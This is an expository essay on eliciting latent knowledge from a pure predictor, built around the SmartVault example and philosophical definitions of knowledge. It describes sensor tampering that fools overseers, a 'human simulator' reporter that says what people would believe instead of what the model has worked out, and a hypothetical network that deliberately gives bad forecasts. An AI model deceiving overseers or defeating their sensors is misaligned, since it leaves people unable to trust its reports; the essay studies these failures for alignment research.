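# What a pure predictor knows: defining knowledge by use when the only goal is accurate prediction

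## A model that only predicts, and the problem of asking it what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. It concerns models that forecast what cameras and other sensors will record. To make a forecast, such a model may work out a good deal about the world that the forecast does not show. This is its latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

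The description uses the word "knowledge", which has no agreed definition. Under some definitions, a system knows a fact when something inside it tracks that fact and guides the system effectively toward a goal. A model that only forecasts takes no actions and has no evident goal, so these definitions seem to imply that it knows nothing and that there is nothing to elicit. One possible solution is to treat accurate prediction as the goal. Judging whether this works requires understanding the forecasting model and the machinery around it.

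### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, such as locks and motors, that can work together in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through the camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

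The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of possible actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. A separate search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast looks best. People set the standard for "best" by watching the forecast footage and judging how it ends, because they could never follow a plan with thousands of small actuator movements. Another model learns to predict their judgments so that the search can run without them.

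The weak point is that people judge the footage, which can look good even when the diamond is gone. Suppose one plan bolts the doors, which keeps the diamond safe from 95 thieves in 100. Under another, the thief takes the diamond, but a screen in front of the camera plays a film of it. If the screen works 99 times in 100, an accurate predictor gives the second plan the higher chance of showing a diamond on camera, so the search picks it. This requires no malice or error, and the camera really will show a diamond. (The screen example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for solutions. The percentages are invented.) Sensor tampering is any change that stops a sensor's reading from depending in the normal way on what the sensor is there to measure.

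Christiano and colleagues say that more cameras would help, but they do not want to rely on them. This is partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could also defeat the added cameras, and partly because they consider it dangerous to need extra sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. Even a guard who visits the vault and writes a report is a sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

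In 2021 its authors called this setup a "simplified caricature", but some robots now run on something close to it. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) trained a video model to predict what a robot's cameras will show if its arm makes a given movement. A separate model that handles both images and text proposes movements and ranks them by inspecting the predicted footage. For a grasp, it chooses the starting position whose final predicted frame most clearly shows success. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes several more systems that divide the work in the same way. These systems already choose actions by how the predicted footage looks, though a robot arm at a table has few ways to fool its own cameras.

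### The reporter, and two ways it could answer

Under the screen plan, the footage will show whatever is playing on the screen, regardless of what happens on the pedestal, so it seems that the predictor must take account of the screen to forecast accurately. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what is going on and then turning the result into footage, though they point out that a real network need not divide so neatly. This picture suggests attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the first stage and training it to answer questions in plain language. If the reporter answered "no" when asked whether the diamond was still on the pedestal, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

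The reporter is hard to train because people can supply answers only for cases they understand. The natural approach is to let a weak AI operate the vault, have people label what happened, and hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly once the plans become too clever for people to follow. The weak AI can even tamper with the camera sometimes, if it does so clumsily enough for people to notice.

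To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the actions, computes probabilities for all the others, and reads off those for the later footage. They assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country".

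Two different reporters would then do well in training. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is in the predictor's variables and looks up which of the person's values covers that point. The human simulator doesn't use those variables. It computes what a person would conclude from seeing the early footage, the actions and the forecast footage.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
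|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors hold | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that goes up slowly | A screen going up, then a diamond | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that goes up between two frames | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

Training compares the reporter's answers with people's labels. The two reporters agree in every row that people can label, so their scores are identical and the comparison gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If people sometimes get a label wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

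The reporters might also differ in how abruptly their answers change. The Alignment Research Center describes a series of robberies in which the screen goes up faster each time. The first time it goes up between two frames, the direct translator's answers hardly change, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "no" to "yes". Sam Marks, an entrant in the contest, proposed penalising reporters for such jumps. The Center's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes the world it describes, so a faithful translation of the list would jump as well.

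Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this difficulty as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it, a training method that does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training may produce an "evaluation simulator", their more general term for the human simulator. If the graders do make mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up as an evaluation simulator. The first result shows only what may happen, and it covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. Someone who examines the predictor's internal state, or has grounds to think training favours translation, can still hope to do better.

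### What makes a predictor pure

The SmartVault as a whole has a goal, at least in the loose sense that its search selects plans for footage that people like. Its predictor only forecasts the footage that would follow from given actions, and people's preferences between plans don't affect those forecasts. The search, the ratings and the actuators are all separate from the predictor. A pure predictor is a model whose only output is a forecast of future observations, and which is trained only to make those forecasts accurate.

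Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish predicting what agents will do and the consequences of actions from being an agent that chooses its outputs for their effects. The model they propose estimates whether statements are true, which goes well beyond forecasting sensor readings, but their condition on training also applies to the simpler predictor. The model trains on a fixed dataset, and what happens after someone uses a prediction is never fed back as a reward. If the wider system needs to act, separate code calls the predictor and takes the action.

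The SmartVault may meet this condition only loosely. To forecast very elaborate plans, the predictor may need training on footage of elaborate plans, and those plans would probably come from the search that relies on its forecasts. Its training data would then depend partly on its own earlier outputs, even though it was still trained only for accuracy.

Weather models are a cleaner case. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, a neural network from Google DeepMind. It takes two successive states of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and produces the next one, on a grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Random noise inside the network makes each run come out differently, and many runs together show the range of weather to expect. Training minimises a penalty for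 the mismatch between these forecasts and the recorded weather, and no actions go into the model or come out of it. (The recorded states are themselves reconstructions from measurements, so they stand one step away from raw sensor readings.)

A model that only predicts the weather has no means of responding to a storm, so people act on its forecasts. *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that such a model helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast in 2025 that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen quickly and strike Jamaica, and the Center issued an advance warning. On average, the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

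Most language models in use in 2026 are a poorer test of what a pure predictor knows than a weather model is, because they have been trained to act as well as to predict. The first stage of their training, pretraining, consists of predicting the next piece of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a later stage that makes the pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a model that combines pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of what it does, and that can operate computers and web browsers. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Unlike a weather model, such models have plausible candidates for a goal, so an action-based definition of knowledge can handle them more easily.

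### Measuring accuracy in bits

Training a model for accuracy requires a number that expresses how bad a forecast was. This penalty is the loss, and a scoring rule supplies it. As *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) defines the term, a scoring rule assigns a loss to a forecast distribution and an observed outcome. FGN's rule suits quantities such as temperature. For a question with a few possible answers, a logarithmic rule is easier to work with by hand:

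loss = −log₂(the probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

Loss is measured in bits. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the camera showing a diamond. If a diamond appears, the loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. If no diamond appears, the predictor gave that outcome a probability of 0.1, so the loss is about 3.32 bits. With a forecast of 0.5, the loss is exactly 1 bit either way.

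Exaggerating confidence raises the average loss under this rule. If a diamond appears in nine cases out of ten, a forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A forecast of 0.99 loses only 0.01 bits when it is right but 6.64 bits when it is wrong, for an average of about 0.68. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasting the true odds always gives a lower average loss than any other forecast. This rule is strictly proper, and so is FGN's. The loss in bits for a stretch of footage is the sum of the losses for its frames, with each frame forecast given the frames before it.

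In the SmartVault, the loss depends only on the footage. If the predictor assigned a probability of 0.99 to the camera showing a diamond, and the camera shows one, the loss is 0.01 bits whether the diamond is on the pedestal or only on the screen.

### The word "knows"

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, in quotation marks. They argue that without this knowledge it could not have correctly predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. The argument is persuasive for elaborate plans, but in the simplest case a predictor that ignored screens might also predict that the camera would show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have a formal definition of knowledge. They list informal criteria for clear cases and leave the final verdict to human judgment because, they say, existing approaches to ELK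 all fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew. Friedl and colleagues also note that no philosophical theory of knowledge is universally accepted. They use the word in its everyday sense and represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of the world.

That may be enough for finding counterexamples, but it is less satisfactory for defining a good reporter. A direct translator answers from what the predictor has worked out, so it differs from a reporter that makes up plausible answers only if there is a fact about what the predictor has worked out. We can usually tell what a person knows from what they do. A guard who knew about the screen would look behind it or call the police, and if he glanced at the footage and went back to his newspaper, we would conclude that he didn't know. The predictor only produces footage of a diamond, just as it would if the diamond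 were there, so it is unclear in what sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

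## Knowledge defined as what guides successful action

We judge that the guard doesn't know about the screen because a guard who knew would do something about it. Alex Flint, an independent AI alignment researcher, tried to turn this sort of judgment into a definition in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). Under his action-guidance definition, knowledge is whatever precipitates effective goal-directed action, so anything that acts effectively toward a goal must contain some knowledge. Flint found a counterexample in the same essay, but his attempt shows what such a definition needs.

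Flint turned to action after trying mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing narrows down the state of another. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) explains that, by this measure, a rock orbiting the Earth gains an enormous amount of knowledge about human affairs from the light that strikes it. By the same measure, a computer that only records everything gains more knowledge than a person who forgets what she saw but can build models from it and act on them.

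Flint wanted a better definition so that he could examine a machine and find out whether it had learned more than its makers expected, without asking it, since it might deceive them. *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Flint would be mildly concerned to find that it stored its sensor data, and much more concerned to find that it was deriving sophisticated models of human psychology from that data. Deriving a model requires no new observations, so it cannot increase the mutual information between the vacuum and the household, but it could greatly increase what the vacuum can do.

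### The relocation test

Flint starts with a computer that has to find a satellite in the sky and send it a message, with enough power for only one transmission. At first it has a good chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is, because it still has time to look. As it collects radio signals it settles on one position, and by the time it transmits, it will fail if the satellite is anywhere else.

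Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible positions and the computer starts with a 90% chance of eventually reaching the satellite, wherever the satellite is. Just before transmitting, the computer has settled on position 4. Its chance has now risen to 99% if the satellite is there and fallen to zero if it is anywhere else, so its average chance over all ten positions has fallen from 90% to about 10%.

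Flint finds this counterintuitive, because people usually think of knowledge as making someone more flexible. He also imagines growing up in a community that bans technology, then leaving and learning to use a search engine. He would cope better in many situations, but he would do worse in any world where search engines exist and give wrong answers. After learning, his success depends on the world being a certain way, and Flint suggests measuring knowledge by how strong such a dependence is.

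His test has four steps:

1. Put a system in one environment and give it time to adapt.
2. Move it abruptly to a different environment. (Flint calls this kidnapping it.)
3. Compare its performance there with the performance of the same system if it had been there from the start.
4. Repeat this for many environments similar to the original one.

If the relocated system does systematically worse than a system that was in the new environment from the start, the size of the shortfall measures how much knowledge it had accumulated about its original environment. Step 3 compares the two because the new environment might be harder. Both systems would face that difficulty, so any remaining difference must come from what happened to the relocated system beforehand.

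Flint applies the test to three computer-driven go-karts. The modelling kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering accordingly. The bumping kart drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The recording kart drives exactly like the bumping kart, but it also saves readings from various sensors to a hard drive.

Each kart is entering a right turn when someone freezes the world and replaces the turn with a left one. The modelling kart needs a few observations to notice the change, and by then it has partly committed itself to turning right. The bumping kart does what it would have done anyway, which is to drive straight until it hits something. So does the recording kart, because nothing on its hard drive affects its steering. With invented times, the results might look like this:

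| Go-kart | Time for a left turn it approached normally | Time for a left turn swapped in at the last moment | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Bumping | 14 seconds | 14 seconds | None |
| Recording | 14 seconds | 14 seconds | None |

Only the modelling kart loses time, so by this test only it has knowledge of the turn, though in this example it is still the fastest kart after the swap. The recording kart scores zero, even though it has more mutual information with the track than the modelling kart does. Flint wanted this result and could not get it from mutual information.

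However, losing time does not show that a kart was right about the turn. A kart that mistook a gentle right turn for a hairpin would also lose time when the left turn appeared, because it had also prepared for a different turn. Flint's informal definition excludes this kart if it drove the original turn badly, since its action there was not effective. The relocation test measures only what happens after the move, so it would need an extra check on performance before the move.

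### The map that sank

Flint's counterexample is a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone else sees the map, and nobody ever acts on it. Moving the ship to another coast would not make it perform any task worse, because no task on board depends on the map, so by this test there is no knowledge. But anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map being drawn, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

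One reader answered that the crew had acquired information and then lost it, which didn't seem very problematic. Flint replied that if knowledge depends on the actions that follow, the ship never had any knowledge to lose. He also ruled out appealing to what the crew might have done with the map, by supposing that the ship had been sailing all along into a storm that was certain to destroy it. His practical worry again concerns the vacuum cleaner. If it had built a model of human psychology, he would want to know this whether or not it acted on the model. Under a definition that depends on action, the model would not count as knowledge until the vacuum cleaner used it, so he would have no warning beforehand.

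Another reader pointed out that Flint's argument about the map also applies to the recording kart. Anyone could take out the hard drive and find accurate sensor readings, so it seems that either both contain knowledge or neither does. The same reader saw a difference of degree, because someone can steer by a map almost at once but would need a lot of computation to get the shape of the track from raw readings. This objection seems right to me for these examples. If the action-guidance definition counts things that someone could use, it therefore needs a limit on how much work the user may do.

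 Flint himself concludes that a finished definition should either recognise knowledge that nobody uses or explain why this is impossible.

### Effective by whose standards?

The sunken map raises a problem about use. A pure predictor raises a different one, because "effective" and "performance" mean nothing without a standard. The standard for the go-karts is getting round the turn quickly, which Flint doesn't need to state because everyone knows what go-karts are for. If the aim were to hit as many walls as possible, the bumping kart would be the expert. With no aim, swapping the turn would still change where the modelling kart went, but the new path would be no worse than the old one.

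Attempts to repair or restate the definition also need a goal. One reader of Flint's essay suggested that a map holds knowledge for a helmsman if he could steer by it without much change to him or to the map. The reader then noticed that a helmsman on the other side of the world, bound for somewhere else, couldn't use the map unless his goal was changed too. John Wentworth offered a model from economics that treats a lack of information as a constraint on choice. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way, but with a note that distinguishes them, he can treat each differently. The model explains what information makes possible without mentioning a goal, but whether the smith's new choices are better depends on what he is trying to make.

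In a discussion of his proposals, Flint accepted that knowledge exists "with respect to a goal", but he still wanted to know what distinguishes an ordinary rock from an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode.

A comment under Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), a collection of ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, proposes measuring knowledge by what a person can accomplish with it. To test Alice's knowledge, the commenter would place her in many environments and see what she can accomplish "by her standards". She knows something about cars if she can drive one to the store to buy food, and she knows more if she can do so with a broken car. To compare her knowledge with Bob's, the commenter would give her Bob's preferences and see how much she accomplishes by his standards.

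The commenter extends this to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Alice may know the location of a steel mine that the machine doesn't. To transfer her knowledge, one could try every physically possible alteration to the machine and keep those that let it do as well as Alice would if she had the same goal.

Demski replied that this depends on a "magic goal/belief division". To give Alice the machine's goals without changing her knowledge, one must already know which parts of her are goals and which are knowledge, and an exhaustive search over alterations doesn't provide that information. The commenter agreed and said the difficulty would have been obvious if the example had involved transferring knowledge between a bird and a dog.

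Demski objects to swapping goals, but judging Alice by her own goals requires finding out what they are. The same behaviour can fit several combinations of goal and knowledge. The guard who goes back to his newspaper may not know about the screen, or he may know about it because the thief has bribed him. We conclude that he doesn't know only because we assume he wants to protect the diamond, and a pure predictor has no such goal for us to assume.

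### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes from three claims, each of which is plausible on its own:

- **Knowledge needs a goal.** A system knows a fact only if something in it tracks the fact and guides its action toward a goal.
- **A pure predictor has no goal.**
- **A pure predictor knows things about the world.**

If knowledge requires a goal and a pure predictor has none, then the predictor knows nothing, which contradicts the last claim. Any two of the claims are compatible, so giving up any one removes the contradiction, but each option has a drawback.

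Someone who denies that knowledge needs a goal must define knowledge another way. Mutual information is the simplest candidate, but it again counts a rock as knowledgeable. Demski considers a definition by the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. This definition doesn't mention goals, but it requires belief, and whether the predictor believes that the diamond is gone is no clearer than whether it knows. Demski calls evaluating this condition the chief challenge of ELK.

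He therefore looks for a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. That correlation would be a good reason to trust the reporter, but it would not show that the predictor knew the fact, because a clever enough reporter could work it out from raw data that the predictor had stored but never analysed. The recording kart's hard drive would also pass this test if such a reporter read its data.

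We can keep the definition and still credit a pure predictor with knowledge if we say that it has a goal, treating each forecast as an action and accuracy as the aim. But then too many things may count as having goals. If serving a purpose were enough to have a goal, a bathroom scale would have the goal of reporting people's weight. This approach may also blur the line that Bengio and colleagues draw between predictors and agents. An agent that wanted accurate forecasts might try to make the world easier to forecast, whereas a pure predictor is supposed to have no such tendency.

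The remaining option is to deny that the predictor knows anything. A direct translator would then have nothing to translate, and something else would have to explain how the predictor forecasts the footage from a camera that was tampered with as part of an elaborate plan.

A milder version says that the predictor has information but no knowledge. Calling it information doesn't settle what the reporter should report. The early footage might contain a faint reflection from which someone with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the thief's face. If the predictor never worked this out, a reporter that leaves out the face is not hiding anything the predictor knows. But the reporter is hiding something if it leaves out a screen that the predictor did work out was in front of the camera. The owner needs an account of the difference between these cases, whether or not it is called knowledge.

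In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues extend the problem to any system trained by the same method that has acquired some "knowledge" that helps it achieve a low loss in training. Low loss has the same role in that description as the goal has in Flint's definition.

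## Whether accurate prediction can count as a goal

Flint came close to treating prediction as the goal in the discussion under *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. A reader asked whether his definition made knowledge "information that pays rent in the form of anticipated experiences", meaning information that changes what someone expects to observe. Flint agreed, but wanted to know what this would look like in physical terms. A pure predictor's expectations can at least be observed directly, because they are its only output. Whether improving them is a goal depends on which of at least four meanings of "goal" we use.

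| What "goal" could mean | For a vault's guard | For the SmartVault's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| An aim that it represents and pursues | Keeping his job | Possibly nothing |
| What the process that shaped it selected for | Survival and reproduction | Low loss on the training footage |
| A standard that someone uses to judge it | How many thefts he prevents | Low loss on any footage |
| The aim of whoever uses it | Keeping the diamond | Keeping the diamond |

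The action-guidance definition doesn't require the system to pursue an aim. Flint's relocation test needed only a standard of speed and didn't require the go-karts to have a goal. Any standard for judging the output is enough, as long as how well an output meets it depends on the state of the world.

We can set a standard for anything, such as judging a rock by how well it stays in place. But the definition also requires that something in the system track a fact and that the system do better because of it. This excludes the rock, which stays put whatever the facts are. It doesn't exclude a bathroom scale, whose spring tracks a person's weight and makes the reading accurate, so under this definition the scale knows the weight. This is a small drawback, since the scale displays the only fact it is credited with knowing and has no latent knowledge to elicit.

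Training repeatedly adjusts a network to lower its loss, which gives us a reason to choose low loss over some other standard. It also means that whatever in the network tracks the world is probably there because it helped lower the loss. But this history is not essential to knowledge. If a freak accident produced an exact copy of a trained predictor, the copy would make the same forecasts in the same way, and it would be odd to say that only the original knew anything.

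A comment under Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* relies on the user's aim instead, proposing that a system contains knowledge if its builder can use it to work out which actions will achieve the builder's goals. By this definition, a USB stick with plans for nuclear weapons would contain no knowledge in an otherwise lifeless universe. The definition gives the wrong answer in the SmartVault. A predictor that takes account of the screen forecasts a diamond on camera, and the search picks the plan that loses the diamond. If the predictor had missed the screen and forecast an empty pedestal, the search would have bolted the doors. Tracking the screen made the owner worse off, so it would not count as knowledge by the owner's aim, and ELK is about this kind of case.

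### The argument for accuracy

Suppose the predictor has to forecast whether the next frame will show a diamond. It outputs a probability, which could have been any number from 0 to 1. In this minimal sense, the forecast is a choice among alternatives. The predictor need not deliberate to make it, just as the modelling go-kart need not deliberate to turn the wheel.

The loss ranks the possible forecasts. If a diamond appears, a forecast that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gave it 0.6 has a loss of 0.74 bits. The first forecast is better in the same way that a six-second turn is better than a nine-second one.

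The next premise is that the best forecast is the true probability, meaning the one that the predictor's information supports. An earlier example showed this for a probability of 0.9, and the general proof is short. Let p be the true probability of a diamond and q the forecast. The average loss is

L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q) ln 2).

The denominator is positive whenever q is between 0 and 1, so the loss falls while q is below p and rises once q is above p. Its only minimum is at q = p.

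With more than two outcomes, the forecast q₁, q₂, … loses more than the true probabilities p₁, p₂, … by an average of Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ). For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Applying this to each qᵢ/pᵢ gives

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

so the extra loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast matches the true probabilities. (This assumes that every pᵢ is above zero.)

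The proof matters for knowledge because some other rules would make many facts useless. Suppose the loss were 1 minus the probability given to what happened. With a true probability of 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 would lose 0.18 on average, and a forecast of 1 would lose only 0.10. A forecast of 1 would be best for any true probability above one half. If a clue raised the probability of a diamond from 0.6 to 0.9, the best forecast would stay at 1, so the predictor could not use the clue. Under logarithmic loss, any clue that changes the probability also changes the best forecast. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 in this example saves about 0.33 bits on average.

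Finally, the people who build the predictor choose the loss before training starts, so we don't have to guess the goal as we did with the guard and his newspaper. This removes most of the trouble with Demski's "magic goal/belief division". If the predictor gives a diamond a probability of 0.1 and a diamond appears, that is a poor forecast, regardless of any other goal the predictor might have had.

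### A model that no longer receives a loss

A network trained for low loss need not be trying to achieve low loss. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet many of them use contraception. Also, engineers usually freeze a network's parameters when training ends. After that, a weather model, for example, gets no penalty for missing a hurricane.

Accuracy can be the standard for judging a forecast even if the predictor does not pursue it, so these points are not decisive. We can still compute the loss of a frozen model's forecast once the hurricane has arrived, just as an examiner can mark a paper after the student has gone home. The modelling go-kart also receives no penalty for a slow turn, and we could still say that it knew the shape of the turn.

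The accuracy standard would misjudge a network with an aim of its own. Suppose the network forecast accurately in training only because accuracy served that aim, and it now deliberately gives bad forecasts of certain robberies while still tracking them internally. Because this tracking doesn't improve its forecasts, it doesn't count as knowledge by the accuracy standard. To understand what the network was doing, we would have to infer its aim from its behaviour, as with the guard. Accuracy is therefore a suitable standard only for a pure predictor, and good forecasts alone can't establish that a network is one.

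### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The action-guidance definition requires outputs whose success depends on the world, but those outputs don't have to change the world. It can therefore apply to forecasts, despite the objection that forecasting isn't acting because a forecast only describes the world. Someone who bets on horses doesn't change the race, but her knowledge of horses still guides her bets and makes them profitable.

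Some forecasts do alter it, and for those the argument for accuracy breaks down. Suppose the customers of a bank read a forecast of whether there will be a run on it, and the chance of a run is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability in the forecast. (The numbers are invented.)

| Forecast probability of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.67 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
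| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.67 bits |

Only the forecast of 0.5 is correct, and it has the highest loss of the three. The proof assumed that p stays fixed while q varies, but here p changes with q. If training selected a system for low loss under these conditions, the system might learn to act on the world in the ordinary sense, by causing bank runs or preventing them, whichever made its customers more predictable.

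This can't happen when a model trains only on records of the past, because the outcome is settled before the model makes its forecast. That is one reason for the condition Bengio and colleagues place on training. The SmartVault's forecasts do affect which plan the search carries out, but each one describes what the camera would show under a given plan, and picking a plan doesn't change that. The risk returns if the model later trains on footage from the chosen plans.

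### What the camera leaves out

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski objects to defining truth as correct prediction. He starts with two idealised systems: Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, and AIXI, an agent built on it. Both treat knowledge as the ability to predict observations, and their hypotheses are black boxes. For such systems, correct prediction is the obvious definition of truth. Demski does not object to this as a way to learn, but he finds it solipsistic as a theory of truth because it leaves no room for statements about people or external objects to be true.

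He calls this a first-person perspective and compares it to the words "left" and "right", which depend on which way the speaker is facing. "West" and "east" belong to a third-person perspective, which other people can share. Two predictors with different sensors would each describe their observations in private terms, and it isn't clear what translating between those terms would mean.

Accuracy serves here only as the predictor's goal. The objection would succeed if accuracy were meant to define truth. The go-kart's goal, getting round quickly, is also defined without reference to what the kart knows. The kart knows the shape of the turn because tracking the shape saves time. Similarly, whether the diamond is on the pedestal doesn't depend on what the camera shows. We can ask whether something in the predictor tracks the diamond without referring to accuracy, and then ask whether that tracking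 makes its forecasts more accurate.

One drawback of this reply is that a predictor can track a fact without counting as knowing it. Suppose a jeweller replaced the diamond with a glass copy before the first frame, and nothing the camera will ever record depends on the difference. A predictor that tracked the swap would forecast no better than one that didn't, so by this standard neither knows about it. The owner, who paid for a diamond, might find this standard inadequate.

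The reply also takes the word "diamond" for granted. That word belongs to the language people share and may not correspond to anything simple in the predictor's variables. In Demski's terms, the reporter has to translate from the predictor's first-person perspective into the human third-person one. If accuracy is the goal, we can identify which variables are useful to the predictor, but we still need a way to translate them.

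### Strawson's weather watchers

So far the argument has assumed that knowledge requires some goal. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures called weather watchers, which challenge this assumption. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a philosophy blog post, quotes his description. The weather watchers are intelligent beings who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, but their bodies make any behaviour impossible, and they are not even disposed to behave.

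A weather watcher who sees black clouds surely knows that they are there, although it will never act on that knowledge. But Strawson's watchers also have desires, and may hope for sun, so his example separates knowledge from action but not from goals. He designed it to refute the view that desiring something means being disposed to act to bring it about.

Two defenders of that view, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, respond that the watchers have no desires, because having a desire requires being able to do something about it. If they are right, the watchers have beliefs but no desires at all, which makes the example a greater threat to the assumption that knowledge needs a goal. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, also allows for such beings. He argues that wanting something to be the case requires a conception of things being the case, so wanting depends on believing, but he thinks the reverse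 is arguably not true.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, explains why Strawson restricts the answer that the watchers would act on their beliefs if they could. The conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals in his body is not, even though it would applaud if someone first arranged it into Milligan. A paralysed person is different because he is already an agent. The same restriction makes it unhelpful to say that the SmartVault's predictor would call the police if it had a telephone and wanted to protect the diamond, since that describes a different system.

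Functionalism offers a better reply. It holds that a mental state's kind depends on its role in the system, whatever the state is made of (*Functionalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, distinguishes functionalism from behaviourism, which considers only inputs and outputs. For a functionalist, a state's causal relations to other internal states also matter, so overt action is one effect among several. Roughley makes this point about wanting, which also affects what people notice and imagine. The point applies equally to belief. A watcher's belief that the air pressure is falling is caused by its sensations, and it causes the watcher to expect rain and to be surprised if the sky clears.

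In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) reaches a similar result without being a functionalist. On his account, to believe something is roughly to fit a stereotype, which is a cluster of dispositions to act, to have certain experiences and to draw certain conclusions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will look there when he wants one, be surprised to find none, and conclude that the fridge isn't empty. The weather watchers lack the dispositions to act, but this is excused because they are incapable of acting, and they still have the other dispositions. If they didn't, Schwitzgebel says, there would be no reason to regard them as believing anything.

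Without action, much of what remains of a belief's role is forming expectations and correcting them. Expectations can be good or bad even if nobody acts on them. A watcher who keeps expecting rain on dry days is predicting badly, and the loss in bits would be a fair measure of how badly. The weather watchers are a good counterexample to a definition that requires overt action, but not to one based on the accuracy of expectations. A counterexample to the second definition would need a watcher that knew something that made no difference even to what it expected, and such knowledge would be much like the map on the sunken ship.

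FGN, the weather model, resembles a weather watcher without sensations, though Strawson would not accept the comparison. He holds, as an intuition rather than an argument, that only beings capable of experience have mental properties. A machine with a round hole and a square hole can sort discs from squares, but he is reluctant to call this a mental ability. He also describes a program that models the economy of Panama and would work equally well for the winds around the Outer Hebrides. He concludes that the program, considered in itself, is about neither the economy nor the winds.

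Scoring a predictor against a particular camera in a particular vault removes some of this ambiguity, because its forecasts are then right or wrong about that camera. But it doesn't settle whether the variables behind the forecasts are about the diamond. Strawson allows that everything causally important about mental content can be present without consciousness, and the SmartVault's owner needs only the causal part. If something in the predictor reliably varies with the diamond's location and shapes the forecasts, a reporter could use it, whether or not we call it mental.

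### Whether next-word predictors have beliefs

Philosophers and computer scientists have had much the same argument about language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a language model on its own, without the software around it, doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. In his example, a model completes an unfinished sentence about which country lies south of Rwanda. It may give "Burundi" a high probability, he says, without knowing where Burundi lies. He compares this prediction to knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", a phrase that states no fact. He is more open to the idea that a larger system built around the model has beliefs, though he doubts that such a system can take full part in human talk about truth.

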